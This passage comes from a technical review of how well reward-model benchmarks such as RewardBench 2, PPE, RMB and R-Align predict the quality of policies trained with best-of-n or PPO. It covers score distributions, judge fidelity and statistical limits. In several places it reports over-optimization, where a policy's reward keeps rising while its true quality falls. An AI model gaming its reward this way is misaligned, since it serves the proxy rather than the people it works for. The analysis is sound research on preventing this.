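The results for the first five measurements are too close to tell apart. This is unsurprising because the ten reward models differ mainly in how many labels the team flipped, and all five measurements respond to that noise. A set of reward models with equal accuracy but different spreads, like models A, B and C, would be a much harder test. Calibration error hardly predicted policy quality at all, which agrees with the earlier example in which model B was perfectly calibrated on random pairs but still had a harmful upper tail.

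#### From accuracy to over-optimization

Wen and colleagues also derive how accuracy should relate to over-optimization in a simple case. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normal with mean zero and with variances σ_r² and σ². Among responses with score s, the average true reward is then d · s, where

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

With d = 0.5, every point of score that optimization adds brings half a point of true reward. The team expresses accuracy as an integral and solves it numerically. A standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives the same relation directly:

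accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π, or d = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to d = 0.10, 75% to 0.50 and 90% to 0.90. Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% therefore multiplies the benefit of each point of score by five.

Under these assumptions, accuracy alone determines d, and true reward never falls as the score rises. The experiments did not follow the formula closely. True reward hardly declined under heavy selection when the reward model with no flipped labels served as the true reward. When a reward model with 15% flipped labels was used instead, true reward fell for nearly all the other reward models, including some with accuracy similar to that in the first case. Noise that varies with quality can cause such a fall, as it did in simulations by Gui and colleagues, but Wen and colleagues did not measure whether it did so here.

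#### Which responses and prompts to test on

Measuring a reward model on responses from the policy it will be used with, as recommended in earlier sections, made no consistent difference in this experiment. Under best-of-n, accuracy on the policy's own responses had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, against 0.70 for responses from Vicuna 7B and 0.75 for RewardBench's original pairs. Under PPO, accuracy on the policy's own responses had the highest correlation, 0.65, but only by a small margin. Randomly flipped labels damage a reward model on all kinds of responses, so a test on almost any responses reveals the damage. The result would probably be different for a reward model that has learned to favour features typical of one policy's responses.

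The quality of the tested responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO optimizing harder, which makes the order of the best responses more important. The PPO result fits the theory that errors near the top do the most harm. The best-of-n result fits less well, since best-of-1,280 nearly always selects from the top 1% of scores. Perhaps the error rate was similar across the whole range, and the middle gave a less noisy estimate of it.

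With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO this advantage disappeared, and the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was 0.15. This may be because training on one kind of prompt can change a policy's behaviour on another.

For a fixed number of scored responses, using more responses per prompt generally predicted policy quality better than using more prompts. This supports using pools of responses, like PPE's, over single pairs. When the budget limits the number of pairwise comparisons by annotators, the benefit of more responses per prompt shrinks quickly for best-of-n and is negligible for PPO.

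### RewardBench 2 predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, *RewardEval* (ICLR 2026), on far more reward models. Each item compares one preferred response with three rejected ones, much like a best-of-4 selection. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The standard 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91 is somewhat too narrow, because many of the reward models are variants that the team trained from the same base models and data.

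The choice of policy also contributed to the figure of 0.87. The team used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They had tried stronger policies, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that choosing among them made little difference. The figure therefore applies to a policy for which a reward model can improve results considerably by choosing good responses.

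For PPO, the team trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, ordinary training | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same origin, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
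| Different base model or training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped preferences, it is −0.72. The positive correlation shows only that the benchmark can be used to identify terrible reward models. The negative one comes mostly from the five reward models with a different origin from the policy, which scored high on the benchmark but produced poor policies. Among the nine ordinary models with the same origin as the policy, the PPO results differ by barely a point and the correlation is −0.26, so a higher benchmark score brought no visible gain once a reward model was decent.

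In the last row, the reward model with the highest benchmark score, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also gave the best result under best-of-16, at 56.4. PPO with the same reward model reached only 54.5, barely better than the starting policy. The good best-of-16 result means that the reward model ordered the starting policy's responses well, at least near the top. The problem in training must therefore come from something that best-of-16 doesn't test. The gaps between scores may have been the wrong size for PPO, the scores may have become unreliable as the policy changed, or the reward model may have been less suited to the training prompts than to the test prompts. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found the shortfall, but they did not compare the score distributions.

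RewardBench 2 recommends that developers reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy, rather than download the reward model itself. Four other accuracy tests, including the original RewardBench and both parts of PPE, gave the same pattern for the 17 models. Correlations among the five tests ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, so switching from one to another would not have helped.

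#### What the Ties score measures

The Ties section is the only part of these benchmarks that compares score gaps within a class of responses to score gaps between classes. This comparison counts for part of the section's score, and the rest depends on whether every right answer to a question outscores every wrong one. Malik and colleagues want training to favour right answers over wrong ones more strongly than it favours one right answer over another.

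Lowering the Ties score when right answers have a wide spread of rewards is sensible for preserving variety, but it does not measure the danger in the upper tail. The score falls even when the extra spread helps selection by putting right answers at the very top. Model B, whose good responses have the narrower spread, would tend to do better on the gap comparison than model C, although C is a much better reward model for best-of-n and for training. In the experiments, the Ties score predicted best-of-16 results less well than most other sections did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the downstream tasks, none of which directly needs the skill that Ties tests. They report no separate correlation between Ties and PPO.

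### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some recent reward models are language models that explain their judgement before naming the better of two responses. In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two such judges had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. RRM-32B chose the right response in 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1%. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B got worse while its reward kept rising.

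The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the right response and also gives the right reason. Choosing the right comforting reply because it uses bullet points, for example, does not count. RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B 44.5%. Gemini 3 Pro generated the reference reasons, drawing on human comments where they existed, and was also used to check whether a judge's reasons matched them. On 53 cases that people also checked, its results agreed well with theirs.

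The team trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against several judges and measured the average score on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The team does not state how many judges the correlations include, but the published numbers are consistent with seven: the six in the results table and RRM-32B. The last two columns below show the correlations recalculated from the results table, without RRM-32B.

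| Test set | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the difference in how well fidelity and accuracy predicted policy quality comes from one judge. Among the other six, fidelity is still the better predictor, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. Fidelity and policy quality also don't always move together. When the team trained Qwen3-14B to improve only its verdicts, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy's average rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. Two of the six judges were also trained with the team's own method, which rewards a judge for matching the reference reasons, so the correlation partly reflects the success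 of that method.

RRM-32B had ordinary accuracy, but training a policy with it led to a bad outcome. The shape of its score distribution can't explain this, because the policy received only two possible rewards. The judge compared each new response with a fixed reference answer and gave +1 if it preferred the new response and −1 otherwise. The training signal therefore depends on how often good and bad responses get +1. Measuring both rates on the policy's own responses during training would show whether the judge had started to reward bad ones, but Lai and colleagues measured the judges on fixed test sets instead.

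### Benchmarks closer to the intended use

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024) compares two ways of testing reward models on the same kind of data. The pairwise test requires the model to prefer the better of two responses, while the list test requires it to rank one winner above every response in a list of losers. Results on the list test correlated more strongly with best-of-n performance on outside benchmarks than results on the pairwise test did.

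Pairwise accuracy and list accuracy can rank reward models differently. On helpfulness, Llama 2 70B Chat judged 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% for a reward model from the Tulu family. On lists, Llama scored 29% and Tulu 36%. Llama judged each pair separately, so it could prefer the best response to one alternative but not to a weaker one. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't produce this inconsistency. List accuracy therefore adds some information about consistency, but it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the responses, which gives an advantage to judges with similar preferences to GPT-4's.

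*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the response that suits a particular user. Both responses in a pair are accurate and helpful, but only one covers the points that matter to that user. The best reward model tested reached 76% accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their pairs predicts the results of best-of-n and PPO better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference do. They judged the resulting policies by the same kind of user-specific criteria they had used to build the pairs, which should raise the correlation. That match is a good reason to use the benchmark if a developer wants policies that meet such criteria, but it is not evidence that the benchmark would predict general quality.

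### How much a handful of reward models can show

A correlation of 0.71 across nine reward models has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.93, and a correlation of 0.37 across seven has an interval from −0.53 to 0.88. Estimating a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.1 would take around 50 reward models, each with its own trained policy. So the PPE result is good evidence that accuracy on human votes has some predictive value, but it can't establish that accuracy predicts better than AUC or that a low quantile predicts better than an average.

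Trying many metrics makes the best one look better than it is. PPE's main comparison covers seven metrics in seven categories of human votes and five metrics on five correctness tasks, for 74 combinations. With nine reward models and 74 independent metrics unrelated to policy quality, the best metric would still reach a correlation of at least 0.75 about half the time. With ten such metrics, it would reach at least 0.54 about half the time. PPE's metrics overlap heavily, which reduces the problem. A fair test would choose the metric using one set of reward models and then apply it to another, and none of these studies did that.

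The correlation also depends on how widely the reward models vary in accuracy. PPE deliberately chose strong models, whose accuracy on human votes runs only from 57% to 67%, while the RewardBench 2 experiments include some that do worse than chance. The wider range would give a higher correlation even if the relation between accuracy and policy quality were the same in both. A developer choosing among the top few reward models faces a range closer to PPE's, where policy quality is harder to predict.

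Repeated training runs would add further variation. PPE trained one policy per reward model, so the margins of error on its Arena scores reflect the limited number of votes but not the variation between training runs. In the study by Wen and colleagues, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with PPO results in the main experiment but 0.48 in an appendix, with the same reward models and the same KL penalty of zero. This 0.13 gap is larger than most of the differences between metrics in their comparison.

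### Properties that remain untested

The way each experiment used the scores limits what it could reveal about their distributions.

| Study | How the scores entered the optimization | What could not affect the policy |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | highest of 16 responses against one of random rank | sizes of score gaps |
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | highest of 1,280 responses | sizes of score gaps |
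| Malik and colleagues, best-of-n | highest of 16 responses | sizes of score gaps, most faults in the top 1% |
| Lai and colleagues | +1 or −1 against a reference response | any difference between responses with the same verdict |

The full range of scores affected the policy only in the PPO runs by Wen and colleagues and by Malik and colleagues, and in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Of these, only Razin and colleagues tested reward variance. Wen and colleagues tested calibration on pairs, and Malik and colleagues measured Ties but did not relate it to their PPO results.

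None of these studies tested whether the separate spreads of good and bad scores predict the quality of trained policies. Nor did any test the true positive rate at a strict threshold, the slope of the ROC curve near the origin or the likelihood ratio among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues tested tail excess only as a predictor of best-of-n performance, where it did about as well as rank accuracy. The studies also didn't test the part of the reward variance that separates good from bad responses, although it determines how fast true reward first rises in the simplest form of training.

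A first test would require no new training, because PPE's nine reward models, the Arena scores of their policies and the policy that all nine runs started from are public. An evaluator could draw several hundred responses per prompt from that starting policy, label them with a correctness check and compute the missing statistics for each reward model. Nine data points would still be too few to choose between similar metrics, and DPO would hide any effect of the gap sizes. But if a wide spread among bad responses does serious harm even at 16 responses per prompt, that spread would most likely appear in the reward models that brought no improvement.
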